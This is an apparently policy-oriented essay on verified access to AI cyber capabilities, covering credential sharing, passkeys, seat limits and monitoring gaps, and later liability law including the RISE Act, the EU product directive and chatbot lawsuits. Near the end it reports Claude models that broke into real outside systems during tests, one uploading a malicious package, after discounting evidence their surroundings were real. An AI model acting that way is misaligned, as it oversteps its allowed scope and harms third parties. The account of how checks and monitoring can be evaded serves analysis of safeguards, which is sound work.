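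The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a company that looked at one account at a time might see nothing odd. The case is weak evidence about how verified accounts would hold up, because ordinary accounts are much easier to open. It does show the limits of protecting logins, because these customers wanted the answers, which anyone with access can pass on.

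In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group was using Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation, and that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor (summarised in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had released the model only to selected institutions. It confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. If Bloomberg was right, the approved institutions could not have kept the group out, however well they guarded their own logins.

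Neither case shows how often verified users lend or rent out their access, and there is no public figure for it.

### What each defence stops

A company that has checked someone's passport must still confirm that later logins come from the same person. According to Yubico (2026), which sells hardware security keys, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026. Biometric Update reports that members who don't comply return to ordinary access.

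To make a passkey, a device creates two linked numbers, gives one to the website and keeps the other secret. At each login the website sends a new random number, the device signs it with the secret number, and the website checks the signature. The secret number never travels over the internet, so a thief can't intercept it. The device also ties each passkey to the real site's address, so it won't sign in to a fake copy.

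A passkey proves that someone has the device and can unlock it. If a tester logs in and then lets her cousin use the computer, the login is still valid. Hassidim and colleagues made a similar point about hospitals, where staff can leave a smart card for a coworker as easily as a password.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes protections beyond the passkey, including shorter sessions, alerts about new logins and a ban on passwords. Users can't recover an account by email or text message, since a thief might control either, and OpenAI's support staff can't recover it for them. An honest user who loses every key may therefore lose the account. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing, in which case OpenAI again relies on the customer's own statement.

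Anthropic's programme adds several controls that depend on the tier. The table also includes the repeated face checks used by the delivery companies.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed passkey | Theft of passwords and fake login pages | A holder who logs in for someone else |
| Short-lived keys | Long use of a stolen key | Quick misuse, or a holder who passes on each new key |
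| Seat limits | An organisation adding large numbers of users | Several people using one seat |
| Managed devices | Logins from a stranger's computer | A colleague using an approved computer |
| Live face check at application | A substitute at the identity check | Anyone who uses the account afterwards |
| Repeated face checks | Long-term lending and renting | A holder who stays available to pass them |
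| Usage monitoring | Harmful requests, whoever makes them | Harmful requests that resemble honest work |
| Ban on passing on raw output | A security firm acting as a front for its customers | A firm that breaks the ban unnoticed |

A program usually connects to an AI model with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. A stolen key that lasts a year will work for another six months on average, while one that lasts seven days will work for another three and a half days, about 98% less. A shorter lifetime helps against a thief who wants cheap access for months, but an attack may take only an hour. Anthropic doesn't allow such keys in its two higher tiers, and from 15 December 2026 it will ban them in Defense Access too.

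If an organisation exceeds Anthropic's limit of 75 or 25 seats, all of its users lose the special access until it is back under the limit. This gives administrators a reason to monitor how many people have access, but it also gives a team with 80 testers and 75 seats a reason to let five of them borrow a colleague's login.

Security firms that use the model for clients must have their own staff operate it and review the finished work. Clients may not send requests or see the model's unedited answers. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme. These rules make resale a clear breach, which matters when the company has to decide whether to remove someone, but they can't physically stop a firm from copying an answer into an email.

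Monitoring is the only defence here that doesn't depend on who is using the account, though limits on what each approved account may do have a similar advantage, because someone who borrows the account gets only the holder's permissions. For example, OpenAI's safeguards still blocked password theft and the spread of malware at the level of verified access it offered in May 2026.

### What 949 shared accounts would do

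In the earlier screening example, the company rejected 90 attackers and approved 94,915 users, 10 of whom were attackers. If 1% of the approved users lend their access, people the company never checked will be using about 949 accounts.

Most of the people who borrowed those 949 accounts are probably harmless. If borrowers are malicious as often as applicants were, one in 1,000, lending adds about one attacker to the existing 10. It would double the number of attackers only if about one borrower in 95 were malicious.

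Borrowers are unlikely to be a random sample, though, because people who fail a check have the strongest reason to look for a way around it. If one in five of the 90 refused attackers finds a willing lender, 18 more attackers gain access, raising the total from 10 to 28. If all 90 find one, the check keeps no attackers out. One careless lender could serve several of them.

Monitoring reduces the damage but doesn't restore the original result. If it still catches eight attackers in ten, five or six of the 28 go undetected, compared with two of the original 10. It may catch fewer, because an attacker's requests are harder to spot among an honest tester's work on the same account.

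This suggests that a company trying to stop attackers should care more about accounts for rent, which strangers can find, than about a tester who lets the person at the next desk finish a job. If its rules treat both alike, most of the enforcement effort could go to cases like the tester's.

### When lending pays

Someone who thinks only about money will lend a credential if the benefit is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if detected.

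| Case | Benefit | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does lending pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time tester helps a colleague | $100 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 | Yes |
| The same, with closer monitoring | $100 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 | No |
| Full-time tester rents to a stranger | $500 | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Occasional user rents to a stranger | $500 | 10% | $2,000 | $200 | Yes |

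Occasional users are hard to deter from sharing or selling their credentials because losing the account matters little to them. A company could give stronger access only to people who need it often, or require a credential that is hard to replace.

Driving tests give a rough idea of the incentive to impersonate someone. A court heard that an impersonator could earn up to £2,000 for passing a test. The testing agency says that in a year with 2,844 recorded cases of cheating of all kinds, prosecutors charged 96 people. If one paid test carried a 3% chance of prosecution, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing about £67,000 to outweigh the fee. The true chance could be higher, because prosecutors can combine several incidents in one case, or lower, because the agency misses some impersonators. One man went to prison for eight months after impersonating learners 12 times.

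The equation also shows why punishment may be the wrong remedy in hospitals. A doctor who lends a student a password gains little personally, but the patient needs treatment and the student has no account. Giving students accounts on their first day removes the benefit of lending. Hassidim and colleagues also proposed letting any user take one action beyond their normal permissions, with a senior doctor notified automatically. They warned that stricter checks such as fingerprints might drive staff back to paper forms.

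Slow reviews by AI companies can create the same pressure to share credentials. Anthropic says high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews. An approved organisation can add members of its named team without a new application, which is better than leaving them to share.

### Should the holder answer for every use?

Amateur-radio rules make the licensee and a borrower who operates the station equally responsible, and an AI company or a legislature could copy them. Account holders would then have more to lose by sharing, since they would risk paying for whatever the borrower does as well as losing the account.

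How much holder responsibility raises L depends on the holder's wealth and the borrower's intentions. Suppose the occasional user in the table owns $200,000, and a borrower might cause $10 million in harm. If one borrower in 1,000 does so and investigators always trace the account, the extra expected loss is $200. That brings the total to $400, so renting for $500 is still profitable. If one borrower in 100 does so, the extra loss is $2,000 and renting is no longer profitable. Holder responsibility should therefore discourage people from renting to suspicious strangers more than from helping colleagues they trust.

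There is little evidence on whether penalties reduce credential sharing. Staff in the hospital survey worked under rules against sharing, which Hassidim and colleagues note can sometimes be a felony. Most of those who answered had still been given someone else's password. Delivery companies suspend riders whom they catch sharing accounts, according to the UK Home Office, yet later that year ministers were still pressing them to increase random face checks. No one can say how much sharing there would have been in either case without the penalties.

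Congress first made straw purchasing a specific federal crime in 2022, according to ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*. Prosecutors had previously relied on other charges, such as lying to a dealer. The assessment's figures can't show whether the new law deterred anyone, because the investigations it covers began before the law took effect.

A sensible rule would hold credential holders responsible for access they chose to share, but for stolen access only if they were careless or slow to report it. They can't control what a thief does, and if they were held responsible regardless, they would have a reason to keep quiet about the theft. Prompt reporting could let the company close the account while the thief was still using it.

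### AI agents acting for the holder

A holder can also lend the credential to software. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, normally acts through its user's account. This lending is usually legitimate, since running agents is one reason people buy access.

The defences in the table work poorly when credential holders use agents. A holder may touch a passkey once in the morning and leave agents working all day. A seat limit applies only to people, so 75 testers can each run 20 agents, 1,500 in total, without exceeding it. A face check can confirm that the holder is at the desk but doesn't show what the agents are doing. Monitoring works better because it covers requests, but the log may not distinguish what the holder ordered from what an agent decided to do.

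Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate this in *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an app's offer to speed up their home internet. The app's agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI visits the user because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which agent approved the change.

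They argue that the law needs to connect every action by an AI to a responsible human, which they compare to banks' identity checks on customers. Verified access could take a modest step in that direction by giving each agent its own key, linked to the holder, that expires quickly and works for only one job. A key for testing a client's website could then give no access to the client's payroll system. A thief who took that key would get far less than the holder's whole account.

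Arbel and colleagues think identifying the human won't be enough. AI agents already make many decisions that no person reviews, and penalising the owner does little to prevent a decision the owner couldn't have foreseen. They therefore propose a new kind of company that humans own and agents run. It would hold money that courts could take if it caused harm. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate, and the agent in charge could give narrower permissions to others. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents to guard the certificate carefully, because without it they would lose the resources they need for their goals.

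That last step depends on agents responding to incentives as the proposal predicts, which nobody has tested in a company of this kind. The narrower claim, that a certificate would lead investigators to the owner, is easier to accept, but it has the same weakness as background checks on gun buyers. A person with a clean record could register as the owner for someone who would fail the check, and the certificate would then lead investigators to the wrong person.

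## Who pays when a verified AI user causes harm?

Identifying the holder of a credential doesn't settle who pays for the harm, because the holder may have no money and the law may not hold the AI company liable. As of December 2026, who pays depends mainly on whether the victim is the user, a client who hired the user, or a stranger who never dealt with the user or the company. The best-known lawsuits so far concern ordinary chatbot users, so for verified users courts will have to reason from older rules, a few new statutes and the terms users accepted at signup.

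### When the user gets hurt

Users make promises to get into a verified access programme, for instance to run background checks on staff or report misuse. If a user breaks such a promise and then sues the AI company over the result, the company can use the broken promise in its defence.

Between businesses, the contract usually determines who pays, because American courts generally hold a firm and its supplier to the terms they agreed when the loss is purely financial. If a security firm's AI agent wipes the firm's servers, the firm will probably recover only what the contract allows. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a new law on defective products, wouldn't help the firm either. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes or property used only for professional purposes.

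Contracts protect a company less well when somebody dies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's death go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. According to *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026), the judge accepted that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim about unsafe design, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

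The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, they call his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that the company's monitoring had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. In a November 2025 filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The company also cited his "misuse" of the product and limits to its liability, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

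Raine was a child with no credential. A misuse defence would be stronger against a verified adult who had described his work and agreed to specific rules. But verification tells the company more about the user, and a company that has people review flagged requests will find it harder to claim it didn't know of a danger. The Missouri gun shop had the same problem after Janet Delana's phone call.

The new European directive will prevent contracts from limiting what a maker owes an injured person. A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so any promise that person broke would matter only as evidence of fault.

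State governments can also sue, and they are not parties to the terms of service. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, with many claims resembling those that states had just settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### When the user's client gets hurt

A patient harmed by a doctor who relied on AI can sue the doctor. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. The same article warns that doctors may one day be negligent for ignoring a tool that has become standard, which would leave them exposed to liability whether they follow the tool or overrule it.

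Whether the patient can also sue the developer may depend on whether the AI advises the clinician or the patient, a distinction Etkin and Joralemon draw. When software advises the clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in a hospital's records, the learned intermediary doctrine may protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient, much as it protects a drug maker. The reason for that protection doesn't apply to a chatbot that advises the patient directly, because there is no doctor between the developer and the patient, and it is unsettled what rule will apply instead.

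Many people already ask AI for medical information directly. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those, roughly 160 people, had changed their medication because of it. In one study that Etkin and Joralemon cite, ChatGPT reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, and verapamil, a heart drug, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure.

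Etkin and Joralemon think this will add to doctors' duties. Ordinary professional standards may come to require doctors to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them. A doctor who didn't ask could then be liable for missing the advice, while the AI company remained liable for giving it. This would increase the licence holder's responsibility without reducing the supplier's.

There is also an argument against giving developers the doctrine's protection at all. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) points out that the rule assumes a doctor can judge the product's risks. When a model invents a fluent chain of evidence, a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect it. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan supports this. Even where the doctrine applies, it covers only warnings, so a patient could still claim that the developer built the software badly.

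### The RISE Act, clause by clause

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or RISE Act. Of the proposals here, it comes closest to letting a user's licence move liability away from a developer.

| Subject | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Professional | Someone with specialised training who holds a licence or other authorisation from a state or federal authority, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises independent judgment when using tools |
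| Error | Output that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or failure at a task within the product's stated or implied abilities |
| Immunity | The developer has no civil liability for errors when a professional uses the product to serve a client |
| Publication | Before release, the developer must publish a model card, which covers training data, test results and limitations, and the model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the AI's behaviour |
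| Redactions | The developer may withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each one in writing |
| Documentation | The developer must tell professionals clearly about known limitations, ways the product fails, and suitable uses |
| Recklessness | Immunity doesn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct |
| Updates | The developer has 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure; if it is late, it loses immunity for later harm that the delay causes |
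| State law | The immunity overrides state claims, except those for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work |
| Start | 1 December 2025 |

The developer's liability depends on how an error is defined and on the exception for recklessness. The immunity covers harm that a reasonable developer could have foreseen, so a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing. This is more protection than the learned intermediary doctrine gives drug makers, because the immunity would also defeat claims about design.

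The immunity also applies regardless of who is suing. Suppose a licensed engineer uses an AI system to check the design of a footbridge for a client. The system gets the load wrong, the engineer misses the mistake, and the bridge collapses and injures a passer-by. The bill would stop her from suing the developer, just as it would stop the client, even though she had no part in choosing the engineer. It also appears to stop the engineer from making the developer cover part of what he owes her.

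California's highest court required a supplier that relies on an expert buyer to show that it actually relied on the buyer and that doing so was reasonable. The RISE Act requires only that the developer publish the right documents, even if the engineer never reads them. However, a victim might argue that an engineer who copied the answer without thinking had not exercised independent judgment. If that argument succeeded, the engineer would not count as a professional under the bill, and the developer would lose its immunity. Developers may therefore be most exposed to liability when professionals do little to check the AI's answers.

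The bill does not cover most verified users of hacking tools. A penetration tester typically has a certificate from a private body, and approval by Anthropic or OpenAI is not authorisation from a public authority. Giving those users' suppliers the same protection would require a new law or a government licence for security testers.

In support of the bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that current rules expose developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state laws discourage investment. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) denies that the bill grants blanket immunity, since developers must disclose how their products work and licensed professionals remain "ultimately responsible" for their advice.

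The main objection is to immunity in general. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a different bill, argues that people with immunity have less reason to take care and that victims must bear losses they didn't cause. The disclosure conditions partly answer this objection, since professionals who know a tool's weaknesses can avoid some mistakes. But the immunity bill requires no outside audit of the model card, so an injured client would have to discover any errors in it afterwards.

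On 3 August 2026, eight months after the bill was due to take effect, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it only as introduced. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, had the same status. It takes the opposite approach and would let people use federal law to sue both AI developers and the businesses that deploy AI.

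### When a stranger gets hurt

A stranger harmed by a verified user hasn't agreed to the developer's terms, so the developer can't use its contract against them. But it is hard for them to show that the developer, as well as the user, did something wrong.

Two lawsuits over the same killing show how differently a court may treat a user and the person the user harms. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate is suing it in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He thought the allegations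 different enough for both cases to continue (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling is procedural and doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable for either death.

A widow in Florida is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 she replied that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

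The argument that verified access weakens most is that the company could not have known. The company's records will help it if it did its checks well and saw nothing wrong, but they will help the victim if its reviewers ignored a warning.

California also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). Air Canada made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal after its website's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about a discount. The airline said the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used such a defence successfully.

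AB 316 applies to users as well as developers, so neither can blame the AI, but they can still blame each other. TechNet, a trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the bill would stop companies from presenting evidence about causation or other people's fault. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows such evidence. A developer can therefore still tell a jury that most of the fault lies with a trained and verified user, and the law doesn't stop it from using the credential as evidence. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail", which overstates how well it protects victims of verified users.

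The European directive protects strangers better. It covers products that companies first put on the market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its maker without proving carelessness. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that also caused the harm doesn't reduce the maker's liability. If the AI system in the footbridge case was defective, the developer would owe the passer-by her whole loss even if the engineer was much more to blame. The developer could then try to recover some of it from him under national law.

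Article 13 doesn't distinguish a careless third party from a malicious one, but a victim of a deliberate attack must first show that the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. A tool that writes working attacks for approved testers may not be defective just because it writes attacks. It might be defective if the company gave access to anyone who typed in a job title, or if the model wrote attacks despite obvious signs that the target had not agreed to be tested.

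Victims also get help with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and if it refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

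But the directive's limits on compensation would exclude major losses from cyberattacks. If a verified user shuts down a hospital's computers, a patient harmed as a result could have a claim, but the hospital could not claim for its lost business or corrupted records.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers should remain responsible for misuse, just as nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. The comparison fits best when an outsider steals a model or a login. A verified user has permission to use the model, so the comparison supports holding the company liable only if it checked or monitored that user badly. Nuclear power also shows the limit of any liability rule. American law caps what operators owe for a radiation accident, but, as Kierans and colleagues note, the cap doesn't reduce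 the harm.

### Harm that no user chose

All these rules are harder to apply when the user asked for nothing harmful. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

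There was no credentialed customer to blame. In a California court, Anthropic could not argue that Claude had acted on its own, though it could present evidence that other people contributed to the misconfiguration. The RISE Act would not protect Anthropic, because no licensed professional was serving a client. The European directive treats a company that develops software for its own use as the maker, but a firm whose servers were harmed would again have no claim under the directive.

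Suppose a verified security firm tells an agent to test a client's website, and the agent breaks into the server of the client's supplier. The firm was careless if it gave the agent an open internet connection and never checked what the agent was doing. The developer was careless if it knew that its models sometimes ignore the limits of a test and did too little about it. A developer that has published an account like Anthropic's can hardly claim that such a break-in was unforeseeable, and a professional customer who has read the account can't easily claim that either. Disclosure may therefore make both more responsible. Under the RISE Act's logic, disclosure would give the developer immunity and leave the customer solely responsible.

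### Which rule makes people more careful?

The rule about who pays also affects whether anyone checks the AI's work and whether the developer makes the AI more reliable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents an economic model of both decisions. A professional, such as an architect, decides whether to go ahead with a project that might harm other people, and an AI system recommends for or against it. The recommendation is right unless the system hallucinates, in which case it is a coin flip. The architect can pay to check the recommendation, which sometimes exposes a hallucination. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but buyers can't see how much it has spent.

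In one of their examples, if we read the numbers as thousands of dollars, a project is worth $4,000 to the architect. Three projects in ten are dangerous, and each dangerous one that goes ahead costs strangers $20,000 and the architect $4,000 in lost reputation. A check costs $200 and exposes 80% of hallucinations.

Suppose the system is reliable half the time. Of 1,000 projects, it approves 525 of the 700 safe ones and 75 of the 300 dangerous ones, so one approval in eight is dangerous. If the architect has to pay for harm, trusting an approval earns him $1,000 on average ($4,000 minus an eighth of $24,000). Checking first earns him about $1,870, so he checks. If the developer pays the victims, the architect risks only his reputation. Trusting the approval earns him $3,500 and checking about $2,370, so he doesn't check.

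The developer's incentive is the opposite. If the architect pays for harm, the developer gains nothing by spending on reliability, because buyers can't see it. If the developer pays, it improves the system. The table shows the results under the example's assumptions about the cost of improvement.

| Reliability at first | Who pays for harm | Does the architect check? | Final reliability | Harmful projects per 1,000 approvals |
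|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Architect | Yes | 50% | 25 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 88 |
| 50% | Architect, but he has no money | No | 50% | 125 |
| 90% | Architect | No | 90% | 22 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 98% | 4 |

With the poor system, making the architect pay prevents more harm because it gets him to check. With the good system, he wouldn't check under either rule, so only the developer's liability improves safety. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves, and that holding the user liable is worthwhile only if it leads the user to check. By that reasoning, the case for the RISE Act weakens as AI systems become more accurate.

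The result in the table is worst when the architect has no money, because neither he nor the developer has much reason to take care. Immunity for the developer would lead to the same result if the certified user could not pay.

Users' concern for their reputation can also change the effect. If a dangerous project did more than about $13,300 of damage to the architect's reputation, he might check the AI's work even when the developer paid for the harm. With a rather poor system, he might check when a liable architect would have turned the project down. Or he might refuse to use the AI because he knew he wouldn't bother to check it. Professionals who could lose a licence are the most likely to behave this way.

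In the model, better user training can also lead to a less accurate tool. When the architect checks every approval and catches 80% of hallucinations, each improvement in reliability saves a liable developer only a fifth as much compensation as it would without those checks, so the developer spends less on improvement. A certificate that made users better at checking could therefore have this effect.

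One result supports the RISE Act's approach. If buyers could see how accurate a system was, they would pay more for a better one. Making users liable would then lead both developers and users to take the right amount of care, as long as users could pay for the harm they caused. A model card might provide that information about accuracy if its tests resembled the professional's actual work. An engineer couldn't learn from an average score over thousands of questions how often the system miscalculates the load on a footbridge.

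The model covers honest mistakes by one user and one developer. It includes no malicious users, so it is little help in deciding whether a developer should pay when a verified customer attacks a stranger.

### Three rules for one accident

Liability could move from the developer to the certified user, as the RISE Act proposes for licensed professionals. Both could remain liable, as they do under California law. Or courts could presume that the developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have created this presumption for developers whose AI was certified by a private body chosen by the state's attorney general. That certificate covers the AI, not its user, but a legislature could offer the same presumption to developers that check their customers properly.

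In the footbridge case, suppose the passer-by loses $1 million, the engineer has $100,000 and no insurance, and the developer has ample funds. The passer-by has a 60% chance of proving that the developer was at fault, or 40% if the court presumes that the developer was careful. If she succeeds, the court puts 90% of the fault on the engineer and 10% on the developer.

| Rule | She collects on average, joint and several liability | She collects on average, several liability |
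|---|---|---|
| Only the certified engineer is liable | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both remain liable | $640,000 | $160,000 |
| Developer presumed careful | $460,000 | $140,000 |

The engineer pays his $100,000 under every rule, and the developer pays the rest of what the victim collects. Under several liability, the choice among the three rules makes little difference to her, because a credential that puts 90% of the fault on the engineer protects the developer almost as well as immunity would.

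If the engineer carried $1 million of liability insurance, the victim would collect her whole loss under all three rules. The rules would then affect only how careful the engineer and the developer were. That makes the RISE Act easier to defend for doctors, who usually have malpractice insurance, than for a security tester working alone. An AI company could reduce uncompensated losses by requiring proof of insurance before giving anyone access to its most dangerous capabilities.

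Insurance won't help much with deliberate attacks, because liability policies normally exclude them. A stranger deliberately attacked by a verified user can usually collect only from the attacker or the developer. In these cases, a presumption in the developer's favour is a reasonable compromise if it applies only when the developer has done real checks and monitoring, and if the court can order the developer to hand over its records of the user. Without those records, hardly any victim could rebut the presumption.

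Some strangers would still go uncompensated, because a careful developer can approve a patient and well-disguised criminal. The European directive addresses a similar gap by letting member states compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money, when no company is liable for a defective product or the liable companies are insolvent.
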